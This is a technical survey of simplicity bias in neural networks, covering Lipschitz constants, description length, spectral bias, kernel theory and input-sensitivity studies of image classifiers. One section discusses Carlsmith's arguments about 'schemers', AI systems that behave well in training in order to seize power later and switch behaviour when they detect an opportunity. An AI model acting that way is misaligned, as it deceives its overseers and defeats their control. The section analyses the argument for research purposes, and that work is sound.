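The theorem gives a number of bits that is enough to describe any function in a set, but many of those functions need far fewer. For example, sin(10,000x) has a Lipschitz constant of 10,000, so the theorem's upper bound at ε = 0.1 is 100,000 bits, but a program of a few dozen characters computes the function exactly.

A random curve can show the opposite case. A coin is tossed at every thousandth of the interval, and the curve rises with slope 1 after heads and falls with slope −1 after tails. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, ten thousand times smaller than the wave's. But any description accurate to slightly better than 0.001 must specify all 1,000 tosses, and fewer than one in a thousand such curves has a program shorter than 990 bits. The random curve is therefore much simpler than the wave by Lipschitz constant but more complex by description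 length. This ranking also depends on the accuracy. At ε = 0.1, ten bits are enough for the random curve, because most of the tosses no longer matter.

A function can have an infinite Lipschitz constant and still contain little information. The San Diego notes consider nondecreasing functions on the unit interval with values between −1 and 1. Such a function can jump, which makes its Lipschitz constant infinite. Describing it to within an error of ε takes only on the order of 1/ε bits, as it does for a function with L = 1, provided the error is averaged over the interval instead of taken at the worst point.

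We therefore cannot infer anything about trained networks' Lipschitz constants from the compressibility of their outputs alone. Any link between the two would have to come from the particular functions that networks produce.

### Complexity on tables without distances

In an online discussion of the random-weight experiments, the blogger nostalgebraist objected to measuring complexity on finite tables of inputs and outputs. Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the paper on low-entropy functions with Mingard, defended the practice.

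The experiments compared networks with a uniform choice among all possible functions, and nostalgebraist objected to this baseline. It is reasonable if the inputs are mere labels, but images and bit strings have distances between them, and hardly any of the functions in the baseline give similar outputs for similar inputs. Any method that takes distance into account even slightly will look strongly biased towards simplicity by comparison. Since nearly all learning methods do this, nostalgebraist argued, the comparison cannot show what is special about neural networks.

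The preference for nearly constant outputs is an example. A uniformly random function of n bits has 2ⁿ independent outputs, one for each input. A perceptron has only n weights, and each shifts the sums for half of all inputs in the same direction, so the outputs tend to agree. LZ complexity is more sensitive to the distance between inputs, because the table lists many similar inputs next to each other.

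Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with reproducing something to within a tolerable error, provides a further example. If we cut the standard bell curve into very many narrow slices and move each slice to an arbitrary place on the number line, the entropy stays the same because the slices keep their widths and heights. But if one slice stays between 0 and 0.1 while another moves to 100,000,000, confusing the two causes an error of about 100,000,000, and errors that large were practically impossible before. Keeping the error small therefore takes far more bits for the scattered slices than for the original curve. Anyone who discards the distances before measuring complexity cannot distinguish the two.

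Shuffling a function's inputs has a similar effect. The function f(x) = x, evaluated at 1,000 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, has slope 1. If the same 1,000 values are randomly reassigned to the points, neighbouring values differ by about a third on average, and the average absolute slope is over 300. The number of points with a value above one half stays the same. A measure that depends only on how often each output occurs, such as the entropy in Mingard and colleagues' theorem, is therefore the same for both versions.

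Skalse accepted most of these observations but did not think they undermined the results. Finite tables were a proxy, and researchers who estimate probabilities by sampling need to make the set of functions finite, because no function would ever appear twice if the inputs were continuous. Skalse's main argument was that most complexity measures give roughly similar values for most objects. If simple functions are more probable under LZ complexity, Boolean formula length and every other computable measure, they are probably also more probable under whichever measure would be ideal for neural networks.

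In reply, nostalgebraist pointed out that this agreement holds for different measures of the same object. Converting a function of real numbers into a table without distances produces a different object, and may remove information that a distance-based measure depends on. Whether the scores still agree depends on how the conversion is done.

This position seems stronger on logical grounds. The sine wave and the random curve show that a smoother function need not have a shorter description, even on the unit interval. Skalse could still be right about the functions that networks produce, but that is an empirical question.

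### Copying a string of bits

Another participant in the discussion held that the relevant kind of simplicity is closer to smoothness than to Kolmogorov complexity. Smooth functions are compressible, but a function can also be compressible for other reasons, such as because it repeats a procedure many times. If networks favour only smoothness, they should be good at filling in values between training examples but have no similar advantage on other prediction problems.

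Skalse thought that Kolmogorov complexity was relevant but agreed that networks do not favour every function with a short program. The example was copying a string of bits from input to output, which takes a very short program. A fully connected network trained to do this only on odd numbers, written in binary, will not reliably copy even numbers. According to Skalse, such a network has no simple way to represent the rule that each output equals the corresponding input. Skalse also noted that copying is very smooth, so it seems to be a counterexample to the smoothness view as well.

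Skalse's counterexample counts against a general preference for short programs, but a preference for low sensitivity would predict it. The network is trained only on odd numbers, so the last input bit is always 1. Always outputting 1 in the last place fits the training data perfectly, and this output has a Lipschitz constant of 0 with respect to the input, whereas copying the last bit requires a constant of at least 1. Training that favoured the least sensitive function would therefore produce the fixed 1 and fail on even numbers, as Skalse described. The same reasoning applies to a network trained only on small numbers, whose leading bits are always 0.

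### How many bits must change to change the answer

Sensitivity on bit strings can be measured as a distance, the number of input bits that must flip before the output changes. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) applies this measure to random, wide ReLU networks. Each network takes a string of n bits, written as +1 or −1, and assigns it to one of two classes by the sign of a single output. Because only the sign counts, the measure avoids the scaling problem of the Lipschitz constant.

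"Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions" proves a result about wide ReLU networks with random weights that classify strings of n bits. For large n, the nearest input with a different class is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away. If the bits are flipped in random order, the average number of flips needed to change the class grows in proportion to n. For a classifier drawn uniformly from all possible ones, the nearest input with a different class is typically one flip away, and random flipping takes two flips on average.

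A rough version of their argument explains both formulas. In units where the network's output typically has size 1, flipping one of the n input bits changes the output by a random amount of about 2/√n. Random flips add up like the steps of a random walk, so the total change after h flips is about 2√(h/n), which reaches 1 when h = n/4. In simulations, the number of flips was closer to n/3.

Flipping the most effective bit each time changes the class in fewer flips. The largest of n Gaussian changes is about √(2 ln n) times the typical one, so the best flip moves the output by √(8 ln n/n). About √(n/(8 ln n)) of these flips bring the output to zero. The full proof replaces the 8 with 2π.

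For n = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the formulas give about 4 well-chosen bit flips or about 260 random ones to change a random network's classification. With smaller inputs, the contrast with a uniformly random classifier is weaker. At 50 bits, an exhaustive search found that 45.4% of random inputs were one flip away from a different class.

Although the raw Lipschitz constant usually rises during training, De Palma and colleagues found that the decision boundary of trained networks was further from real images than the formula for untrained, random networks predicts. They trained 400 networks to tell odd from even digits in black-and-white MNIST images, with an average test accuracy of 98.8%. Random strings of pixels remained about 4.3 pixel flips from the boundary, as the formula predicts. In a separate analysis of 20 trained networks, correctly classified test images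 were 10.47 flips away on average and misclassified ones 2.30.

De Palma and colleagues also conclude that insensitive classifiers all have low Kolmogorov complexity, because they make up an exponentially small fraction of all classifiers and a code reserved for them can use shorter descriptions. But a function with a short description can still be sensitive. Parity has a short program, yet flipping any one input bit changes its output, and random networks produce it with a probability that is exponentially small in n. In this case, compressibility without insensitivity was not enough to make a function likely, which supports the view that the bias is towards smoothness.

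This result depends on the activation function. With tanh and certain weight sizes, the distance to the nearest change of class still grows as √(n/ln n), but the factor in front can shrink exponentially with depth. At realistic sizes, a deep tanh network could therefore be much more sensitive than a ReLU network.

### Frequency and compressibility in the same networks

A direct test of Skalse's claim is to apply several complexity measures to the same functions. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, in *Neural Redshift*, did this for networks with random weights and two continuous inputs. They evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid of points, which turns the function into a small greyscale picture, and computed three kinds of score:

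- The frequency score breaks the picture down into waves and takes their average frequency, with stronger waves counting for more.
- The polynomial score does the same with polynomials of increasing order.
- The LZ score rounds the outputs to ten levels, reads the grid column by column and measures how well the resulting sequence compresses.

The scores rose and fell together across the random networks. Teney and colleagues call them closely correlated and show scatter plots, but give no correlation coefficients.

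This supports Skalse's expectation, but part of the agreement comes from how the researchers computed the LZ score. A slowly varying picture contains long runs of the same grey level, which compress well. The researchers also tried reading the grid in zigzags and spirals, which made little difference, but these orders keep neighbouring points together too. Shuffling the points would have removed the runs, and the LZ score would probably have agreed much less with frequency. The networks also ranged from almost flat functions to ones resembling noise, and most measures will agree over such a wide range. The correlation does not show whether networks prefer the more compressible of two equally smooth functions, which is the point in dispute on the forum.

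The choice of activation function had a large effect on complexity. ReLU networks produced low-frequency, compressible functions at every depth and weight size tested. GELU, Swish and SELU, three smoother relatives of ReLU, behaved similarly, although their complexity rose slightly with depth and larger weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with both. Layer width made no difference.

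Other components also affected complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept it low for all activations. Layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values to a standard size, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values by one another, as attention layers do, increased complexity. In an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, replacing the standard GELU with ReLU made the generated sequences more compressible, while using tanh or sine made them less compressible.

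None of the three scores is a Lipschitz constant. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 1,000, but the three scores stay the same because they ignore the function's overall scale. The finding that ReLU networks stay simple at any weight size is therefore about the function's shape and does not mean that its slope stays small.

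A control experiment is evidence that this preference comes from the architecture. Teney and colleagues built a network whose weights directly set the strength of each wave, so that random weights favour no frequency over another. They trained it with gradient descent on some of the pixels of a photograph. It fitted those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the remaining pixels looked essentially random. Gradient descent alone therefore did not produce a preference for smooth functions in this case.

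Training can also move a ReLU network away from simple functions when fitting the data requires it. Networks trained on the photograph became more complex as they fitted its details. When the researchers then shuffled the trained weights within each layer, the ReLU networks became simple again, because their complexity had depended on the exact arrangement of the weights. Random draws are very unlikely to produce such an arrangement. Shuffled tanh networks kept some of their complexity, because part of it came from the larger size of the trained weights.

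### Simplicity arguments about scheming

Some researchers have used results about simplicity to reason about the goals of future AI systems. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines whether training might produce a schemer, a system that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. One argument for expecting this is that many goals could motivate scheming. If training favours simple solutions, it can produce a system with the simplest of these goals, whereas a system that does what its designers want must have a goal from a much narrower set.

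Carlsmith objects that such arguments often leave "simple" undefined. It could mean that a short program can do the same thing as the network, or that the network uses few weights to do it. Some writers call a hypothesis simple when it has a high prior probability, which makes the claim that simple hypotheses are more probable true by definition.

Carlsmith cites the work of Mingard and colleagues on random weights as possible evidence that training favours simplicity in a more substantial sense, though he says he has not investigated it in depth. He suspects that the theoretical bound behind it is nearly empty, because any distribution over weights allows short codes for the functions it makes probable. He finds the measurements with LZ complexity more informative. The bound alone cannot show that networks are biased, but it has some content when the architecture has a short description,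 because a function's Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on the network that produced it.

Even if training does favour simple goals, Carlsmith expects this to give schemers only a small advantage. A capable system will already represent concepts such as honesty and reward, so the only extra information a goal needs is a pointer to one of them. If the system has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one weight per bit, the simplest scheming goal would save at most about 50 weights compared with an average goal, in a network that might have a trillion. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how networks encode goals.

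Evidence about smoothness has little bearing on the argument about schemers, which concerns the length of a goal's encoding inside the network. Carlsmith's example, that training is more likely to join a row of dots with a straight line than with a complicated curve, describes a preference about outputs. A schemer and a well-intentioned system could give the same outputs on every training input and be equally smooth on those inputs.

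The two would differ when the schemer detected an opportunity to act on its plan. If a very small change in the input triggered the switch, the function would have to be steep at that point, and a preference for low Lipschitz constants would make such a function less likely. If real opportunities looked very different from anything in training, the behaviour could change gradually between the training inputs and those opportunities, and the preference would have little effect.

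## Do networks learn slowly varying functions first?

ReLU networks with random weights mostly compute low-frequency functions. Gradient training then adds higher frequencies, usually in increasing order. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) found this and named it spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found it independently and named it the frequency principle in *Frequency Principle*.

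### Ten sine waves in one target

Rahaman and colleagues built a target function on the interval from 0 to 1 by adding ten sine waves, with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles. They sampled it at 200 evenly spaced points and trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units for 80,000 steps. Every 100 steps they split the network's output into waves and compared each wave's strength with its strength in the target. Each step used all 200 points, so small-batch sampling added no randomness.

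The network fitted the slow waves first and the fast ones last. The researchers then repeated the experiment with amplitudes that rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Failing to fit the fastest wave now added a hundred times as much squared error as failing to fit the slowest, but the order stayed the same.

A further experiment tested how noise in the weights affects the fitted waves. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network on waves with 10 to 50 cycles, moved its weights a fixed distance in a random direction and measured the waves again, averaging over 100 directions. The fast waves were much less robust than the slow ones. The researchers conclude that the weights must be finely tuned to one another to produce a fast wave, and that such settings take up little of the volume of weight space. This is consistent with the rarity of complex functions among random draws.

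Xu and colleagues saw the same order in a tanh network trained on sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x), then looked for it in image classifiers. Frequency here means how rapidly the output changes as the image changes, not how fine the details in the image are. Fully breaking down a function of hundreds of pixels into waves is infeasible, so they smoothed the labels instead. The slow part of the target at each image is a weighted average of the labels of nearby images, and the fast part is the remainder. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks up to the size of VGG16, a deep image classifier, the relative error fell much faster for the slow part than for the fast part.

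### Why wide networks fit slow waves first

With squared loss, a small step of gradient training changes the output f at an input x by approximately

Δf(x) = −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the training points xᵢ with targets yᵢ. The function K(x, x′) is the neural tangent kernel. To compute it, one takes the derivatives of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to each weight, multiplies them and adds up the products. It measures how much a correction at x′ also moves the output at x. In a very wide network each weight barely moves, so K stays almost constant, and training amounts to kernel regression, a linear method.

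The eigenfunctions of K are patterns of error that keep their shape under this update and only shrink. One step multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so after t small steps a fraction of about exp(−ηλt) remains. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that training wide networks reduces the error in this way, at a separate rate for each eigenfunction.

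Suppose one pattern has λ = 1 and another has λ = 0.01. At ηt = 5, the first pattern's remaining error is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, and the second's is e^(−0.05), or about 95%. The second pattern needs a hundred times as many steps to reach 0.7%.

If the training inputs are spread evenly around a circle, K depends only on the angle between two inputs, and the eigenfunctions are sine waves. The eigenvalue λ of a wave comes from multiplying K by the wave and summing over all angles. A smooth kernel hardly changes over one cycle of a high-frequency wave, so the positive and negative halves nearly cancel and λ is small. With smooth activations, nudging a weight changes the output by a smooth function of the input. K is built from these functions, so it is smooth too.

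Xu and colleagues proved that, in tanh networks with one hidden layer and small weights, lower frequencies almost always contribute a larger gradient than higher ones. Large weights weaken the argument because they make tanh almost a step function. This may explain why Teney and colleagues found that random tanh networks became more complex as their weights grew.

ReLU has a kink, so the eigenvalues fall more gradually. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues calculated in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) that, for a two-layer ReLU network with inputs on a circle, the eigenvalue for a wave with k cycles falls as 1/k², so learning time should grow as k². In their experiments, the time to reduce the error to 5% grew as k^1.94 in a two-layer network and as k^2.11 in a residual network with ten hidden layers. For inputs on a sphere, it grew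 roughly as k³.

The theory is less accurate for another example. A network trained on the sum of waves with k = 4 and k = 14 fitted the slow wave after 50 passes through the data and the whole sum after about 22,000. That is about 440 times as long, whereas training time proportional to k² would give a factor of about 12. The two times may reflect different standards of fit.

### When a faster wave comes first

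The kernel argument ranks patterns by eigenvalue, which frequency predicts only imperfectly. Basri and colleagues showed that the eigenvalue λ is zero for every odd frequency from 3 upwards when a two-layer ReLU network has no biases (the constants added before each activation). Such a network can represent a wave with four cycles around the circle but not one with three.

Wang and Gu (2026) studied models that add up fixed functions with trainable coefficients in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*. They proved conditions under which the lower of two frequencies is learned first, but stressed that this need not happen in general. For example, a model with the components 0.1·sin(x) and sin(10x) learns the fast wave first. Its eigenvalues are in the ratio 0.01 to 1, so 95% of the error in the slow wave remains when the fast wave is almost complete. Wang and Gu also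 distinguished a model's learning speed at a given frequency from its capacity, the share of that wave it can represent at all. Longer training helps with low speed but not with low capacity.

What a network learns first also depends on the data. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, a 2026 paper on deep networks in the nearly linear regime, describes spectral bias as a bias towards the principal modes of the dataset, the patterns that account for most of its variation. In its example, the inputs first pass through a layer of random sine waves. If the frequencies of these waves centre on zero, the network learns low frequencies first, but shifting the centre can make it learn other frequencies first.

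Rahaman and colleagues changed which functions were easier to learn by placing the inputs on a flower-shaped curve in the plane. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned fast waves along the curve. The coordinates swing back and forth along the petals, so a function that varies slowly across the plane can oscillate quickly along the curve.

Changing the optimiser seems to matter less than changing the architecture. According to *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025), the bias towards slowly varying functions also appears with quasi-Newton methods, which use estimates of the loss's curvature to rescale their steps. By contrast, *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports experiments in which Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions, captured high-frequency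 signals within a few iterations, though very flexible activation functions may make them more sensitive to noise.

### Low frequency is not the same as low slope

The wave A sin(2πkx) has a Lipschitz constant of 2πkA, its steepest slope. A wave with 50 cycles and amplitude 0.1 has the same constant, about 31, as a wave with 5 cycles and amplitude 1. A bias towards low frequency favours the 5-cycle wave, but a bias towards a low Lipschitz constant favours neither.

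The experiment with ten sine waves doesn't distinguish these two biases, because the higher-frequency waves were also steeper. Their Lipschitz constants ranged from 31 to 314 when the amplitudes were equal, and from 3 to 314 when the amplitudes rose with frequency. Xu and colleagues give a more informative example. They trained a network to solve Poisson's equation, a standard differential equation, in a case where the solution contains the waves sin(x), sin(4x)/4, −sin(8x)/8 and sin(24x)/36, which have Lipschitz constants of 1, 1, 1 and 2/3. Among the three peaks they tracked in the solution's spectrum, the lower frequencies still converged first. The loss was essentially the squared error in slope, so the higher-frequency waves still contributed substantially to it despite their small amplitudes.

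Basri and colleagues give an example in which a preference for low frequencies conflicts with a preference for a low Lipschitz constant. They trained a deep network on points with a gap between them, and it filled the gap with a low-frequency wave. A straight line would have had a smaller maximum slope there, but would have added some high frequencies.

Frequency and the Lipschitz constant are still related. Rahaman and colleagues showed that the strength of the high frequencies in a ReLU network is limited by its Lipschitz constant times its number of linear pieces. A network therefore needs a large constant or many pieces to represent strong high frequencies, and the spectral norms of the layers did rise as the network fitted them. But a large constant doesn't imply high frequencies, since a low-frequency wave also has a large constant if its amplitude is large enough.

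*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* similarly argues that overall sensitivity cannot distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. The paper took one version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and replaced its ReLUs with increasingly smooth activations. After fine-tuning, a measure of overall sensitivity stayed at 0.31 to 0.32, while the ratio of coarse-detail sensitivity to fine-detail sensitivity rose from 1.59 to 2.42. Coarse and fine detail correspond to frequencies within the image, however, so the ratio does not measure spectral bias as Xu and colleagues define it.

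### Linear classifiers first

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) studied the order of learning without using frequencies. They measured how much information a network's predictions give about the correct labels, and how much of that information remains once a linear classifier's predictions are known. The difference is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains.

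One task was to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image belonged to the first five classes or the last five. When the network had just reached the linear classifier's accuracy, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance. A classifier of equal accuracy that made its mistakes at random explained only 31%. This comparison somewhat favours the linear classifier, because the researchers chose it to match the network as closely as possible but did not fit the random classifier to anything.

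The network later overtook the linear classifier, and the researchers compared the network with small convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. Each small network explained nearly all of the original network's performance up to a certain stage of training and then levelled off, although the stages were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks. The amount of performance that the linear classifier explained did not shrink noticeably, even after the original network had fitted every training example.

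A network in a near-linear stage of training need not have a low Lipschitz constant. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that its decision boundary may be very complex even when its predictions on the data mostly agree with those of a linear classifier. A linear function can also be arbitrarily steep.

The kernel derivation cannot fully explain learning in stages, because it treats each eigenfunction separately, so learning one never helps with another. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) studies networks whose weights move far enough that learning one pattern can help with the next. It conjectures that training time depends on the target's "leap", roughly the largest number of new input variables the network must combine at once. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one variable to those already used. The last term alone has a leap of 3 and takes much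 longer to learn when there are many inputs. The paper proves a version of the conjecture for a class of functions and two-layer networks.

### Which function remains once the data are fitted

The order in which a network learns does not by itself determine the function it ends up with. Xu and colleagues also solved their Poisson equation with the Jacobi method, a classical procedure that corrects fast waves first, whereas the network corrects slow waves first. Both work towards the same solution because the equation has only one. The order affects the result if training stops early or if many functions fit the data.

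Rahaman and colleagues tested the effect of stopping early by adding a wave of noise to the labels of two MNIST digits. When the noise had a high frequency, the error on clean validation data fell early in training, before the network had learned the noise, then rose as the network learned it. The noise's amplitude barely affected the lowest error. Low-frequency noise did more damage because the network learned it along with the digits. Even without deliberate early stopping, training may not fit the data completely. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that high-frequency error often remains after the loss has effectively stopped falling.

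When many functions fit the data, the learning speeds also influence which one training reaches. Each correction at a training point adds a copy of the kernel around that point, and the kernel consists mostly of low-frequency waves. *Explicitizing an Implicit Bias of the Frequency Principle in Two-layer Neural Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) analyses this effect in wide two-layer ReLU networks whose output starts at zero. In this model, training ends at the function that has the smallest total penalty on its waves among all those that fit the data. Higher frequencies are penalised more.

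For one-dimensional inputs, the penalty is roughly the square or the fourth power of the frequency, depending on the size of the initial weights. The power affects whether the final function has a low Lipschitz constant. Penalising the square of the frequency minimises the total squared slope. The resulting function joins neighbouring points with straight lines, and no other function that fits the points has a lower constant. Penalising the fourth power minimises the total squared curvature, which gives a smooth curve.

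Straight lines joining the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) have slopes of 1 and −1, so their Lipschitz constant is 1. The curve through the same points with the least total squared curvature is 1.5x − 0.5x³ on the first half and its mirror image on the second. It has less high-frequency content because it has no corner, but its Lipschitz constant is 1.5, the steepness at its ends. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, larger initial weights gave nearly straight lines between the data points and smaller ones gave smoother curves. By this calculation, the smaller weights give the stronger bias towards low frequencies but do not minimise the Lipschitz constant.

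A network can also retain what it learned early after fitting noisy labels completely. Nakkiran and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier with far more input features than training examples. One feature agrees with the label except in a fraction p of cases, and the others let the classifier memorise individual examples. Some classifiers that fit every training example do no better than chance on new data, but SGD from a suitable starting point finds one with an accuracy of 1 − p, the same as using the informative feature alone.

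The amount of data also affects how complex the final function is. Marty and colleagues found that, as training sets grew, networks moved from simple but misleading features to more complex ones. Their theory predicts a switch when the better fit saves more bits in describing the labels than are added by describing the more complex function.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found spectral bias in full-size image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the changes to training that improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near examples of each class. A single Lipschitz constant for the whole domain would not show this difference.

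## Input sensitivity in thousands of image classifiers

Novak and colleagues tested whether networks that are less sensitive to changes in their input generalise better. They measured sensitivity close to the data because a network can be steep in regions that contain no photographs. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In their largest experiment, they trained 335,671 networks with randomly chosen settings. Widths ranged from 1 to 65,536 neurons and depths from 2 to 65 layers, with five activation functions, five optimisers and either true or random labels.

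Most of the analysis covers only networks that fit their training data perfectly, so differences in training accuracy cannot explain differences on test images. On CIFAR-10, 2,160 networks met this condition. Parameter count and training loss would both have been poor guides for choosing between them. The network with the best test results had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data, and its training loss was many orders of magnitude higher than that of some networks with worse test results.

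### Slope and the number of linear pieces

The study's main measure is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities, averaged over test images. Its square gives the expected response to small random noise. A small change Δx in the input changes the output by approximately JΔx, and the squared length of that change is

Σᵢ (Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ Δxⱼ)²

Multiplying out the square gives products of the form Jᵢⱼ Jᵢₖ Δxⱼ Δxₖ. If the noise adds an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance ε to every pixel, the products with j ≠ k average to zero and those with j = k average to εJᵢⱼ². The expected squared change is therefore ε times the sum of the squared entries of J. For example, if a single output has slopes of 3 and 4 along two inputs and ε is 0.01, the expected squared change is (9 + 16) × 0.01 = 0.25.

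Dherin and colleagues describe geometric complexity as very close to this measure, apart from its use of raw scores and training images.

The other measure counts linear pieces. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given input, and the on-off pattern across neurons identifies the linear piece containing it. The researchers shifted an image sideways through 28 positions, joined these into a closed path, and counted how many neurons switched on or off along it. The count measures how often the slope changes, but not how steep the function is.

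### Near the training images and away from them

Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer MNIST network 128 times and followed its output along ellipses through the input space to compare its behaviour near real images and away from them. On an ellipse through three training images of different digits, the Jacobian norm fell sharply near each image. It was lower overall on ellipses through three images of the same digit. Along random ellipses, which don't pass near any real image, it stayed high and roughly uniform. The density of neuron switches followed the same pattern.

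Part of the drop in the Jacobian norm is unavoidable. A path from a 3 to an 8 has to cross a decision boundary, where the probabilities change quickly, while at the training images the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class. The switch counts do not involve softmax, so they are better evidence that the function is simpler near the data.

That simplicity may appear only late in training. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) tracked the density of linear pieces around training images. The density rose until the network fitted the data and fell much later, as the boundaries between pieces moved towards the decision boundary. In a small MNIST network, the final fall began after about 10,000 steps. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using the statistics of each batch, weakened the effect, and in one residual network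 the density never fell. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) reproduced the late fall. By contrast, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reported that, on a simple MNIST task, the distance to the nearest boundary between pieces stayed about the same throughout training.

### Changing one setting at a time

Novak and colleagues next compared pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed in a single setting. Networks trained with true labels, data augmentation, ReLU activations or small batches had a smaller generalisation gap and a lower Jacobian norm than their counterparts. The switch counts followed the same pattern except in the comparison of batch sizes.

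Two of these results are almost inevitable. A function must be steep to fit random labels, and data augmentation here meant training on shifted and mirrored copies of each image, which directly teaches the network to ignore those changes.

The ReLU networks were less sensitive and generalised better than those using HardSigmoid, an activation whose output stays between 0 and 1. This result is more informative because one might expect a bounded activation to make a network less sensitive.

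All the full-batch networks were trained with L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method, while the small-batch networks were trained with SGD and its variants. The difference in sensitivity between the two groups could therefore come from the training algorithm rather than the noise of small batches.

### Steepness tracks the gap better than the number of pieces

When all settings varied at once, networks with a lower Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller generalisation gap on all four datasets. The number of switches did not generally correlate with the gap, because larger networks have more neurons that can switch.

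*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) found further problems with counting pieces. The study followed similar paths of shifted images through two convolutional networks, VGG8 and ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10 with varying amounts of label noise. Noisier labels should require a more complicated function, but while the number of pieces rose with noise in ResNet18, it fell in VGG8.

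The number of pieces is a poor measure of how much a function bends, because neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope. A curve with a thousand tiny kinks can be straighter than a curve with one sharp kink. Gamba and colleagues therefore measured the area between the network's output along a path and the straight line joining its values at the two ends. This area was larger with noisy labels than with clean ones in both networks, and it predicted test error better than the number of pieces did. When they widened ResNet18, the number of pieces kept growing even after the area and the test error had started to fall.

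These results extend Novak and colleagues' finding to convolutional networks only loosely, because the measure captures bending rather than slope. A steep straight line, for example, has an area of zero. Patel and Montúfar derived an upper bound on a ReLU network's total variation over the data from the density of pieces there. This bound is compatible with the failure of piece counting, since a network may have many pieces and still vary little.

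Novak and colleagues think the correlation with the gap reflects a property of natural images. Small changes to a photograph rarely change what it shows, so the correct classifier is insensitive, and a less sensitive network is more likely to resemble it. They warn against extending the result to tasks such as weather forecasting, where this assumption may not hold. The correlation does not explain why large networks end up less sensitive. They conjecture that a large network has many insensitive ways to fit the data, while a small one has so little freedom that it needs extreme weights.

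### How confidence affects the measure

Novak and colleagues also tested whether the Jacobian norm predicts errors on individual test images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than those of correctly classified ones.

Their explanation assumes that the raw scores are about equally steep everywhere. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the slope of p is then roughly proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999 or 0.001. The measure is therefore small whenever the network is confident, whether it is right or wrong. Measurements on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images matched the formula closely. Since the formula treats the steepness of the raw scores as constant, most of the variation between images must have come from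 confidence.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) derives a similar result for generative models. If the output weights behave like independent random numbers, the typical Jacobian norm of the output probabilities depends only on those probabilities, up to a constant factor. The norm shrinks to zero as the probability of one option approaches 1.

Differences in confidence can also produce a correlation between sensitivity and test error across networks. Suppose two networks have equally steep raw scores and choose between two classes, so the sensitivity of the output probability p is proportional to p(1 − p). Network A gives its answer a probability of 0.99 on 90% of test images and 0.5 on the rest, while network B gives 0.99 on half of them and 0.5 on the other half. The average of p(1 − p) is 0.034 for A and 0.130 for B, so B looks almost four times as sensitive only because it is unsure more often.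 A network that is unsure about more test images will usually also misclassify more of them.

This may partly explain why Novak and colleagues found the Jacobian of the raw scores less predictive, but raw slopes also depend on the arbitrary scale of the scores, which would weaken their correlation with accuracy in any case. Novak and colleagues could have removed the effect of scale by dividing the raw slope by the margin, as Peleg and Hein later did, but they did not report that comparison. The switch counts agreed with the Jacobian norm in three of the four paired comparisons, which is some evidence that confidence is not the whole explanation.

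Later work does not always distinguish the two versions. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) cites Novak and colleagues as evidence that geometric complexity correlates strongly with generalisation. But geometric complexity uses raw scores, which were the weaker predictor in Novak and colleagues' study.

### Output sensitivity in convolutional networks

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity before the softmax. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to test images, averaged the resulting change over the class scores, and took the variance of that average. They did this for common convolutional architectures trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The logarithms of sensitivity and test loss had a correlation of 0.97.

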